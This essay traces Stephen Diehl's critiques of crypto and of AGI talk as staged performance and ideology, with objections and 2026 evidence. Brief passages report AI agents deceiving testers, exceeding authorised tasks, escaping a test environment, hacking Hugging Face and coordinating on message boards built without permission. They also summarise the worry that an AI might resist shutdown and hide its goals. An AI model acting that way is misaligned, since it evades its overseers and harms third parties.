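# Stephen Diehl's critique of AGI talk as ideology

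## From criticism of cryptocurrency to criticism of AI talk, 2021 to March 2024

Stephen Diehl is a software engineer and writer in London who became known for attacking cryptocurrency and later criticized the way the technology industry talks about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though there is no agreed definition. In blog essays dated from 2023 onward, Diehl treats AGI talk as a performance, a secular religion and a political ideology, and argues that it raises money and concentrates power. Diehl also makes claims about the technology, chiefly that the AI systems of the time would not lead to AGI. A reader could accept the criticism of AGI talk and reject the claims about the technology, or the reverse.

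Diehl had worked on payments and market infrastructure, he told Rational Reminder in *Understanding Crypto 5*, and had once tried to sell blockchain technology, the shared databases on which cryptocurrencies run, according to El Cronista's *por que las criptomonedas son una estafa y un casino*. He began posting against crypto in February 2021, and an older index of Diehl's *Blog* lists 35 entries from that month to January 2023, most of them also against crypto. In 2022 he published *Popping the Crypto Bubble* with two co-authors. He also drafted the *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy*, which asked the US Congress not to write special rules for crypto. Its lead signatories included Sal Bayat, Tim Bray and the security expert Bruce Schneier, and by Diehl's count 1,500 people in the industry signed it. BNN Bloomberg introduced him as a leading crypto sceptic and co-founder of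 the Center for Emerging Technology Policy, a UK-based group that does policy advocacy "on behalf of technologists", according to Blockworks' *Stephen Diehl*.

### The argument about crypto

Diehl laid out his case against cryptocurrency step by step in November 2022, just after the crypto exchange FTX failed, in the Current Affairs interview *The Entirely Predictable Collapse of FTX Exposes the Failures of Regulators*. Bitcoin began as a way to send payments without a bank. Its design caps the supply at 21 million coins while demand swings with the mood of speculators, which makes the price too unstable for everyday purchases. Bitcoin is also flawed as an investment because it earns nothing, whereas a house can earn rent and a share is a claim on a company that sells something. Anyone who sells a bitcoin at a profit takes that profit from a later buyer, who must then hope to find another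 buyer. People in finance call this a "greater fool" asset.

The book has a more formal version. If an asset pays no income and may collapse at any time, its price has to grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on the return buyers demand and the chance of collapse. Suppose buyers want 5% a year and see a one-in-five chance each year that the price drops to zero. The price then has to rise by about 31% each year it survives (1.05 divided by 0.8), and more and more money has to come in to keep it rising.

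So the sellers need to give the next person a reason to buy. Diehl complains that the industry changes its story roughly every six months: a payment system, then a new internet, a hedge against inflation, an investment that moves independently of the stock market. Buyers have trouble checking these claims because the sellers present them with what he and his co-authors call "technobabble, heterodox economics and populist anger". The anger goes back to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, which made a currency without banks seem just.

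Diehl thought that some people in crypto were sincere believers and others were cynics. He described the core believers as having something like a "secular religion", in which the dollar and the nation-state would fall and they would rule afterwards. Among the cynics was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. When Bankman-Fried explained part of the business on a podcast, the journalist Matt Levine compared it to a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. According to Current Affairs, Bankman-Fried replied that there was "some validity" to that. Diehl, retelling the exchange minutes later, turned the reply into a gleeful confession. In his essays on AI, Diehl again considers whether the people who spread a story believe it, and again makes others' statements sound stronger than they were.

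*Book Review*, published on Tim Swanson's blog in August 2023, ranks the book last among the blockchain books reviewed to date. The reviewer, whom others had long labelled a crypto critic, had expected to like it. The reviewer objects that the bibliography omits a whole chapter, that semi-technical explanations keep ending in cries of "scam", and that the history contains errors ("hodl" came from a drunken forum post, not an acronym, and the chronology of China's crackdown on crypto mining is wrong). The reviewer also notes that all three authors had worked at Adjoint, a firm that announced a blockchain product in October 2017, and that Diehl was still promoting blockchains that December. The book does not explain what changed his mind.

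Most of these are faults of scholarship, and the errors in the opening chapters don't affect the point about greater fools. The reviewer wants a citation for the claim that people now use crypto almost only to speculate, but allows that it may be true. A more serious complaint is that Diehl and his co-authors ascribe one aim to the whole field, to reinvent money outside existing power structures, and one underlying worry, about centralised power versus anarchy. The reviewer has sat in meetings with regulated firms that deal in crypto and does not recall anyone mentioning anarchy. People build and buy the same thing for different reasons, and a critic who assigns them all one ideology should give some evidence. The same applies to Diehl's later writing about AI.

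### The movements around AI

Bankman-Fried was a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who consider effects on the far future a leading moral priority. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them see such a risk in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The rationalist community, centered on the website LessWrong and related blogs, shares that concern and is more broadly interested in improving reasoning. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name is a play on effective altruism, instead want technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible. Some people belong to more than one of these groups, but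 accepting one group's views doesn't require accepting the others'.

### From a product to a worldview

*Posts tagged policy* now dates the earliest of Diehl's essays on ideology to February 2023, but its dates may be unreliable. An April 2024 copy of his older index ends at January 2023 and lists none of these essays. It also dates one crypto post to November 2021, while the current list dates it to January 2022. Diehl may simply have stopped updating the older index.

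*Deconstructing the Worldview of Peter Thiel* is dated February 2023 but cites interviews from 2025, so Diehl has revised it since. Thiel is the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir. Diehl spends about two-thirds of a very long essay on exposition. In his account, Thiel takes from the French critic René Girard the idea that people want things because others want them, that this imitation breeds rivalry and then violence, and that societies vent the violence on scapegoats. Thiel adds a Christian end-times story, in which the Antichrist is a world government that wins power by promising peace and safety and exploiting fear of catastrophe, including fear of AI that escapes human control. Thiel even expects the Antichrist to look like an effective altruist. Since one of Silicon Valley's most influential thinkers regards alarm about existential risk as a possible road to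 tyranny, the Valley's beliefs should not be treated as a single creed.

Diehl concludes that Thiel's whole theory rationalises self-interest. He borrows Theodor Adorno's remark that if a lion had a consciousness, its rage at the antelope it wants to eat would be its ideology. Thiel's theory suits a billionaire who would like to escape democratic control. This charge alone settles little, because a belief can suit its holder and still be true, but Diehl has separate objections. One is that Girard counted violent myths as confirmation of his theory and peaceful ones as cover-ups, so nothing could refute it. Another is that Thiel's claim that technology has stagnated leaves out renewable energy, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Diehl's inclusion of AI among "transformative breakthroughs" seems inconsistent with what he says about it elsewhere. The passages that trace Thiel's politics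 to unkindness at Stanford or to a fear of death are weaker, and Diehl calls the fear-of-death explanation speculative.

In *The Rise of Anti-Liberalism in Tech*, dated November 2023, Diehl moved from criticising one man to criticising an industry. He argues that Silicon Valley has gone from humanist optimism to contempt for liberal democracy. His examples are Elon Musk, who suspended journalists' accounts after buying Twitter and changed the rules at will; neoreaction, whose followers want to replace democracy with rule from above; and e/acc. He ties e/acc to the philosopher Nick Land and calls it nihilistic, a wish to push capitalism and technology to extremes whatever the human cost. Musk's conduct is a concrete case, but Diehl quotes nobody who holds the e/acc view he describes, and supporters who expect faster progress to make people better off would not recognise themselves in it. He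 also does not try to show how many people in the industry think this way. The essay does not mention AGI. In May 2025 Diehl returned to its idea that a belief in rule by gifted individuals goes together with control over technology, this time under the name technofascism.

### The satirical guide

Diehl's next piece, *Silicon Valley's (totally not a cult) Ideologies*, dated 20 February 2024, is a mock field guide with 33 entries, about half of which begin by calling somebody a nerd. Diehl lists it under both *Posts tagged "humor"* and *Posts tagged philosophy*. The text may have changed after it was posted, because the entry on AI doomerism includes a gag about counting the letter R in "strawberry", a chatbot test that became a running joke only later that year.

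The piece is satire, so Diehl shouldn't be held to every line, but it does make some serious claims. He suggests that effective altruists can justify anything with enough calculation, and cites Bankman-Fried as proof. But one fraudster shows only that people can abuse a way of reasoning, which is true of most moral reasoning. Diehl also says longtermists neglect the living for the sake of hypothetical people thirty thousand years away. That criticism applies to arguments that depend on vast future populations, but not to anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe could come within decades, since people alive today would be among the victims. In his account, rationalists trust data and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to settle questions that also involve ethics and feeling. He describes e/acc supporters as expecting AI to solve everything, dismissing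 doubters as "doomers" and wanting nothing to slow AI down.

The entry on singularitarianism concerns people who expect superintelligent AI soon and want to make it friendly. Diehl accuses them of inconsistency because some devote their lives to hastening something they believe will cause total extinction. He ends with "Feel the AGI, Amen". Will Douglas Heaven wrote in a *Technology Review* article, excerpted in Mind Matters' *At tech mag*, that Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings. Diehl's charge of inconsistency holds only against someone who regards extinction as certain. A person who puts the chance at one in ten, and who expects a rival to build the system anyway, can coherently want to build it first and more carefully. That reasoning can also be used to justify a potentially very profitable business,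 and Diehl's suspicion is more convincing as a point about that incentive than as a point about logic.

Diehl is no less critical of AI doomers. He says they spread fear because it gets attention, are frightened by feeble chatbots, and propose more AI as the remedy. The last charge fits a laboratory that warns of disaster while building AI, but not people who want development stopped. More interestingly, both entries describe an "AI god" that is about to arrive. Beneath the mockery, Diehl is pointing at a premise that hopeful and frightened believers share and never test when they argue with each other. His entry on millenarianism, the belief that a sudden and total transformation of the world is near, adds that believers move the date whenever it passes. Unlike most of the guide's claims, that one could be confirmed or refuted with a record of dated forecasts.

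### End times, and the backlash against AI

On 1 March 2024, Diehl made the religious comparison in earnest, though still about crypto, in *The Dark Eschatology of Crypto Ideologues*. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world. Diehl sees a similar pattern in crypto, whose prophets predict that the present monetary order will collapse, that owners of the right asset will come through safely, and that those who foretold the collapse will lead whatever comes next. They already own the asset, so they profit from the prophecy. He calls the politics "aristo-populism", a revolt in the name of ordinary people, with the gains going to early buyers and billionaires. *Networks, Cryptography, and the Next World to Come* (Pucheu, 2024) also describes religiosity and end-times rhetoric in crypto communities, so Diehl is not the only source for this observation. Diehl's political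 alarm is harder to support. He concedes that the wish to end democracy lies far outside mainstream opinion, but still demands "forceful and overbearing regulation" to hold it off.

Three days later, by his dating, Diehl applied much the same scheme to AI in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, which explains why so many people, especially on the left, had turned against it. He argues that the technology industry had used up public trust on social media, crypto and the metaverse. Some leading figures in AI, he says, ranked future people or digital minds above the needs of the living, and some hoped for artificial successors to humanity. They talked of "building god" and curing all diseases. Companies trained their models on the work of writers and artists without asking, while predicting that AI would take those people's jobs. Diehl adds the signs of a financial bubble and a list of harms,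 among them energy use, disinformation and confident falsehoods, which he thought might justify pauses in deployment. His openness to pauses puts him closer to some of the doomers than the guide would suggest, though for quite different reasons. His explanation of public distrust is plausible, but a novelist can resent the use of a book without ever having heard of longtermism, and Diehl offers no survey to show which of these causes moved people.

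In the second half of the essay, Diehl makes concessions to AI that he never made to crypto. He had called complete rejection of crypto the only intellectually defensible position in *The Complete Argument Against Crypto*, from April 2022, but he says critics who see no uses for AI are wrong. Programmers had taken up coding assistants, and office workers were drafting emails and reports with chatbots. He considers much of that office work to be what David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", but people were getting through it faster. His argument against crypto therefore cannot apply in full to AI. The price of a coin that earns nothing depends on the story told about it, but a firm with paying users also has a business, so the story can explain only the part of its price that the business does not. Diehl had wanted crypto banned, whereas he thinks a ban on types of neural network would probably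 fail under the US First Amendment. He prefers fines for training on copyrighted work without a licence, and also raises audits of training data, liability rules and a tax on automation as options.

Much of the essay depends on Diehl's judgement that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were sophisticated pattern-matchers with no clear path to the results their makers promised. He thought that transformers, the design these models use, would "almost certainly not" bring AGI, "whatever that means". He concluded that observers who hear such promises will suspect either profound delusion or deliberate misrepresentation. That suspicion depends on his technical judgement, because if a path does exist, the same promises are forecasts, though perhaps bad ones. Diehl did not choose between delusion and deceit in this essay. Six months later, in *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe*,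 he settled on deceit, comparing the industry's leaders to professional wrestlers who stage a fight and present it as real.

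## AGI talk as a staged performance, September 2024

*AGI Discourse as Kayfabe* opens with the claim that industry leaders who talk about AGI "are not sincere" and that most people know it. Diehl explains the insincerity with two borrowed ideas. Kayfabe is the wrestlers' word for passing off a staged fight as real. Many fans know the fight is staged, and insiders call them "smart marks" because they see through the show and choose to believe it anyway. Simulacrum is the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's word for a representation no longer tied to any original. He compared it to a map that comes before the territory, so that people arrange the land to suit the map. For Diehl, AI research is the territory and the predictions about AGI are the map.

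These ideas fit together less well than he suggests. Kayfabe requires people backstage who know the truth, so the wrestling comparison implies that leaders lie. Baudrillard's simulacrum can persist without anyone lying, because everyone may take the representation for the real thing. The essay moves back and forth between the two ideas.

Diehl's target is the talk about AGI. He concedes that the companies do real work and that their models do "interesting and useful things", with capabilities he calls genuine but limited. He forgets this concession when he writes that the spectacle has become more meaningful than any actual technical development, a strange claim given that some programmers use coding assistants every day.

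### How the performance works

Diehl begins by arguing that researchers can say they are building AGI because nobody knows what it would look like or how to recognise it. They can change what the term means, and with it the goal, and still appear to be making progress, an advantage he calls "conceptual arbitrage". He gives no examples, but Hanna and Bender (2025) collected several in *The Myth of AGI*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people do. In a leaked agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft instead used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no pithy one-sentence definition. Heaven (2025) argues in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* that the lack of a precise definition makes the idea "undebunkable" and lets believers keep moving the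 date.

A system could meet one of OpenAI's two definitions of AGI without meeting the other. A company could earn $100 billion from software that fails at most jobs, and a system that could do most jobs might earn its owner little if rivals sold the same thing cheaply. But that doesn't make the term meaningless. People can recognise a billionaire as wealthy even though "wealthy" has no agreed threshold. A forecaster can also drop the term and name a task and a year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of the complaint, without accusing anyone of bad faith. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025), they argue that AGI is not a clear threshold that anyone can act on, and that AI's effects will depend more on its gradual spread than on sudden breakthroughs. This is a reason to stop treating AGI as a milestone.

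Diehl says the story of imminent AGI now shapes research, funding and hiring more than the models' actual capabilities do. Start-ups adopt fashionable terms because investors look for them, and researchers describe their work in whatever language attracts attention. People then hail a new model as a step toward AGI because the story has led them to expect one. Venture capitalists get deals out of this, journalists get readers, researchers get grants, and even critics get a platform to call for more research on AI safety.

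Diehl doesn't follow a single investment through this circuit. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, explained part of the mechanism in 2025. Recent large models improved as companies added data and computing power, which are expensive, and the promise that AGI is always close keeps investors paying for them. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* gives the reasoning behind what it calls "faith-based investment strategies": if AGI could solve every other scientific problem, then building it is the only problem that matters. Vagueness helps justify high valuations. In a hypothetical case, an investor who sees a 1% chance that a company will be worth $10 trillion can justify valuing it at $100 billion, and the $10 trillion figure is hard to dispute if nobody can say what the prize is. At Donald Trump's January 2025 press conference announcing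 Stargate, a plan to build AI infrastructure, SoftBank chief executive Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Hanna and Bender open their article with the remark.

The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), gives a plainer account, in which investors are buying AI companies' promise that an employer will replace a worker with AI, keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. This overlaps with Diehl's account, since a machine that could replace most workers would be AGI under OpenAI's charter. But an investor can believe AI will replace call-centre staff and have no opinion about AGI, and Diehl offers no way to tell how much money each promise attracted.

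Diehl casts the participants in this economy as wrestling characters. The heroes, or "faces", are founders and prophetic technologists who perpetually promise that AGI is eighteen months away and post cryptic hints on Twitter. The villains, or "heels", are AI safety advocates, whose warnings create the urgency that justifies investment in the field they attack. Policy makers and the heads of technology platforms play the authority figures, who make a show of regulating but leave the underlying distribution of power unchanged.

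Diehl says the people best able to debunk the AGI story mostly have careers that depend on it. He calls the resulting silence, which nobody organised, an "epistemic conspiracy". When a demonstration fails or a deadline passes, insiders call the failure "learning" and the delay "responsible development". But many experts have expressed doubt when asked. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers cited by the AI Now Institute, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up the approaches of early 2025 would produce AGI. Diehl's point may therefore apply better inside the companies than across the profession.

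### Deceit or incentives

Diehl's essay makes two claims about motive, which need different evidence. The first is that leaders say things about AGI that they don't believe. This claim appears in the opening sentence and in later passages, where participants "knowingly play roles" and vagueness is deliberate. The second is that money and careers keep the story going whatever anybody believes. Diehl switches to this claim midway, when he calls the system "less a conscious deception and more a self-reinforcing framework". Near the end he grants that some participants believe the story, while others signal to insiders that they know it is a show.

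The incentive thesis is much easier to defend than the deceit thesis because it only requires people to notice which statements bring rewards. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) similarly treats hype as a structural part of an economy in which venture capital dominates technology. To establish the deceit thesis, Diehl would need to show that leaders say one thing in public and another in private, but he quotes no emails, leaked meetings or former colleagues. Some indirect evidence emerged in autumn 2026.

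Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of the responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

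These answers make it hard to believe that most people at Anthropic privately think the story is false. They would have had to keep pretending in a questionnaire, even when predicting what would happen to their own jobs. Still, Anthropic ran the survey, and employees who own shares benefit when outsiders share their optimism. The company may also favor applicants who believe the story. Marcus (2026), in *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy*, mentions a report that it has sometimes asked applicants whether they could accept its stock falling to zero, a question that puts off people who come for the money. The published percentages also don't separate the executives, whom Diehl called insincere, from everyone else.

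Belief in the mission seems to vary within Anthropic. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei was worried that new hires had not joined for the mission. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a split between true believers and people looking forward to the company's stock market listing. This looks more like Diehl's spectrum of belief than kayfabe, because a chief executive who thought the mission was a show would have less reason to care whether the staff believed in it, though even a cynic may prefer employees who work for a cause.

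Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Futrelle (2026) recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that Coxon said industry insiders "earnestly" believe AI could drive humanity extinct by the end of the decade, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI to its makers' intentions, publicly agreed and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. People seldom quit a job like Coxon's over something they don't believe. Coxon had worked at two of the labs and could report what colleagues there thought, which is more direct testimony than anything in Diehl's essay. But Coxon is a believer, who may have been quick to see belief in others, and the testimony mostly concerns researchers. Hubinger kept the job and so gave up less by speaking, although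 few employers would ask for such a statement.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is weaker evidence. Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026. His complaint is about how OpenAI works, not what its leaders expect of AGI, though a reader who suspects that the company's safety talk is partly for show could count it in Diehl's favour. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal the same month titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He is presumably sincere, since urging staff to leave the labs is an unlikely way to promote them, but his sincerity is no evidence about the people who run the labs.

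OpenAI's decision to shelve its GPT-6.1 Astra model is harder to interpret. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the model had fallen short in the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and that OpenAI had dropped a release planned for October. Holding back a product costs money, so the tests were probably not just for show. However, the reported faults were deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, which customers would also object to, so a company with no opinion about superintelligence might have made the same decision. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

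One piece of evidence concerns a leader directly. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, reports that the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead talked about Coxon, saying that Coxon's main concern had not been Anthropic. Coxon disowned that account almost immediately. The evasion lends some support to the suspicion that leaders adjust what they say to their audience, but not to the idea that doom is a sales pitch, because Amodei had a clear opportunity to make that pitch and avoided it.

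The leaders may be wrong without being dishonest. The computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that agents built on large language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he guesses that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, act out of a faith in salvation by technology. On the evidence so far, that is a better guess than Diehl's opening sentence, though a particular executive could still be lying.

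### Objections and replies

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Diehl's essay. The objections considered here answer its argument, and nobody addressed them to Diehl.

One objection is that a claim can be useful to the speaker and also true. A dentist who recommends a filling gets paid for it, but the tooth may still be rotten. Diehl's best reply is that self-interest weakens the claim as evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a founder would announce imminent AGI if it were near, and a 60% chance if it were not, because the announcement raises money either way. By Bayes' theorem, the announcement multiplies the odds that AGI is near by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6). A listener who started at 20% should move to about 27%, and one who thinks the founder would say it regardless should not move at all. This is a good reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but not a reason to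 think AGI is far off. Claims by critics who have built an audience by debunking should be discounted in the same way.

It is also unclear how useful the warnings are to the industry. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the industry to a company selling a microwave that paralyses its owners and may kill them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's extraordinary power. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that companies like Anthropic issue warnings and then take in tens of billions of dollars, though the warnings are not necessarily the reason. Smith is thinking of customers, and investors may well react differently. But by September 2026 Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*,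 were discussing fear of extinction as a possible risk factor for the Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings.

Diehl's theory is also difficult to refute. If a deadline passes, insiders are absorbing failure, and if a model improves, they are hailing another "step toward AGI". When OpenAI shelves a model, "responsible development" is already on his list of excuses. Diehl himself had criticized René Girard's theory of violence for being difficult to refute. His best reply is to give up the deceit thesis and say what the incentive thesis predicts. People with a stake in the story should expect more from AI than people without one. Anthropic's staff do, but so would insiders who were simply better informed. People who leave should also be freer to admit that the story is hollow, but the evidence from several prominent departures goes against this. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely,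 and then warned about AI (Fortune, 2026). The same article groups Coxon's resignation with Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. All of them left with a warning. Diehl could say that they gave up a salary to gain a platform, but then it is hard to imagine a departure that would count against him.

The same article is relevant to Diehl's claim that the story runs ahead of the technology. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike had said nearly the same thing in a post that drew 6.1 million. A second article in Fortune (2026) suggests that the public was readier to listen because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fear of runaway AI was decades old, so in that sense the story did come first, but it took an event to make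 so many people pay attention to it.

The third objection is that Diehl's account of the villains, like the attack on doomers in his satirical guide, fits the laboratories better than it fits people who want AI development stopped. Hanna and Bender, who have no sympathy for such people, say that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky does not rule out even bombing a data centre. That position would be unlikely to attract investment in data centres.

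The best reply is that the effect of the warnings matters more than the intention behind them. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings about existential risk make flawed systems look all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race with China, and so strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) adds that talk of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, mocked Senator Bernie Sanders on similar grounds for hosting a panel on the existential threat of AI. This is a serious argument, but it abandons the wrestling comparison, because a heel knowingly plays a part. It also depends on the warnings' net effect, and some of the industry's opponents have found them useful. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* uses the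 companies' own statements to argue against the product. Blix and Glimmer, who are also hostile to the industry, complain in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that critics who dismiss doomerism as advertising fail to understand what is going on.

### Seymour's version

Two years after Diehl, Richard Seymour reached much the same conclusion in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but without accusing anyone of lying. Seymour borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Seymour argues that such people want to build superintelligence before someone worse does, so the danger becomes their reason to go ahead. Seymour notes that such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, which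 Google had recently bought. This explains why someone would warn of extinction and still work on AI, which looks like acting in Diehl's account.

Unlike Diehl in his essay, Seymour also tries to show that the extinction story is wrong. The story assumes that an AI could acquire an unintended goal, such as avoiding being switched off, and then seek power and hide its intentions to pursue it. Seymour replies that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may describe the model's behaviour in terms of goals because the description predicts well, but they are then summarising a regularity. Writers of criti-hype go further and treat those goals as causes that generate further goals.

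Some popular writing does make this slip, but the argument proves less than Seymour wants. A thermostat heats the room even though it has no inner life. Likewise, if a system reliably behaves as though it wanted to stay switched on, the people dealing with it face the same problem whether or not it really wants this. Futrelle makes the point about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which could not feel excitement but acted as if they did, and which planned the break-in together on message boards they had built without permission. Seymour's own magazine, Jacobin, also published a different view that same month. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) accepts that AI poses major threats and says that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power.

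Seymour describes sincere people whose beliefs happen to serve their industry. This account keeps the incentive thesis but drops the comparison to wrestling. Diehl had by then moved in the same direction. In May 2025 he began to write about AGI as something its promoters believe in.

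## AGI belief as religion and politics, May 2025

Diehl wrote *The Technofascist Mind* to help one side win elections. He addresses political strategists and journalists because "we need to win in both 2026 and 2028" against people who, he thinks, hold the United States in an iron grip. He says journalists are right to call these people anti-democratic but have not explained what these people want, and that many of them are proud to be called "fascist". His evidence is the time he has spent "observing, reading, and even working with" them. He cites no survey or interview, and the only technology leaders he names are Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

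Diehl uses "technofascism" to mean a radical belief in hierarchy, a rejection of democratic equality, a reverence for technology and intelligence, and the conviction that a technological elite has the right to decide humanity's future. He concedes that it lacks the look and myths of twentieth-century fascism. Its opposite is "democratic humanism", which he thinks perhaps 70% of people share, whether they got it from the Enlightenment or the Bible. A table near the end contrasts the two on eight points. Democratic humanists hold that value lies in the individual person, that society serves its people, and that authority comes from the consent of the governed. Technofascists hold that value lies in an abstract system such as civilisation or intelligence, that people serve the system, and that authority comes from the competence of those who govern.

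The table doesn't allow for mixed cases. A longtermist may value each future person as an individual and still ask people alive today to make large sacrifices. A central banker governs by competence, but under a mandate from elected politicians.

### The twelve traits

In Diehl's account, technofascists are cynical about other people, believe in natural hierarchies and prefer abstractions to lived experience. They tell grand stories about destiny, read science fiction as a blueprint, and argue for taboo ideas to show how clever they are. They want code and markets to replace awkward human contact, think evolution has made life a brutal contest, value religion as a way to keep order, and see empathy as a fault in human reasoning. They also expect the world to be transformed soon and fear death. Diehl adds a thirteenth trait, the use of psychedelic and dissociative drugs, which he says not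 all of them share. Four of the traits bear directly on AGI.

The "grand narratives of destiny" concern the whole future of humanity, from space colonies to existential risk. Diehl thinks they appeal because they make the believer important, and because modelling a threat such as misaligned AI is easier than reducing inequality. The industry's leaders tell such stories. Dario Amodei, for example, expects AI to bring peace and prosperity, and wrote that "this is where humanity was already headed". Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, quotes the line in *Beginning the intelligence age*, an August 2026 essay for the American Social Science Research Council (SSRC). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses two essays that tell such stories and finds that they present decisions by particular firms and investors as the next stage of a history that nobody chose.

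Diehl repeats a well-known joke about a company that proudly builds the "Torment Nexus" from a novel called *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. He says technologists admire the machines in *Star Trek* and ignore its socialism, or enjoy the power struggles in *Dune* and miss its warning against messiahs. In his view, they come to think that people can build whatever they can imagine, and perhaps should, and they put ethics second. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, agrees that science fiction has inspired generations of engineers and says it can "sweeten" a concept, valid or not. But a critic could equally accuse people who fear AI of taking the stories literally, though they have kept the warning.

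Diehl's millenarians expect the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human understanding, or some similar rupture within years or even months. His category of millenarianism includes transhumanism (the wish to re-engineer human beings), work on existential risk, billionaires' bunkers, private enclaves, the belief that AI is the next stage of evolution, and a "secular Rapture" in which a chosen few escape to Mars or into computers.

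The last of the four is fear of death, which Diehl thinks technologists turn into projects for living indefinitely. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a 2023 article by the philosopher Émile Torres, reports that Sam Altman signed up with a company that preserves brains for possible uploading to a computer, and gave $180 million to a start-up that works on longer life. That shows a wish to live longer, which is not unique to technologists. Diehl had called this explanation speculative when he applied it to Peter Thiel alone, and here he extends it to a whole group.

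### How belief licenses power

Diehl's central political claim is that these beliefs let people justify what they could not otherwise defend. He says longtermism supplies a "utilitarian framework to justify neglecting immediate crises". Torres gives the arithmetic behind this fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people, while 1.3 billion people live in poverty today. On those figures, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save 10^18 expected lives, about 770 million times the number of people in poverty, which makes almost any present harm look small by comparison.

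In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan replies that longtermists treat such results as paradoxes to solve and do not act on them. The large funders support a range of causes, including some that help people alive now, and nobody rearranges their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. People who think an AI catastrophe is near have enough reason to worry without counting future people, since a one-in-ten chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. Brennan concludes that the dispute is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This conclusion is too hasty, because someone who put the chance at one in 100,000 would expect 80,000 deaths among the living, and might well spend the money on malaria unless they also counted future people. Diehl's objection to longtermism therefore matters most where the risk is small.

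*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that talk of extinction crowds out present problems largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms has in some cases grown alongside such talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Diehl, however, is writing about people with money and influence, and the study doesn't settle whether such stories affect funding or political agendas. Torres gives him some support on this point in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, saying that effective altruism began with global poverty and that most of its leading figures and grantmakers have since moved toward longtermist causes. Torres's earlier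 article cites a former member's report that the movement's leaders once tested a scoring system in which people lost points for working on poverty or climate change.

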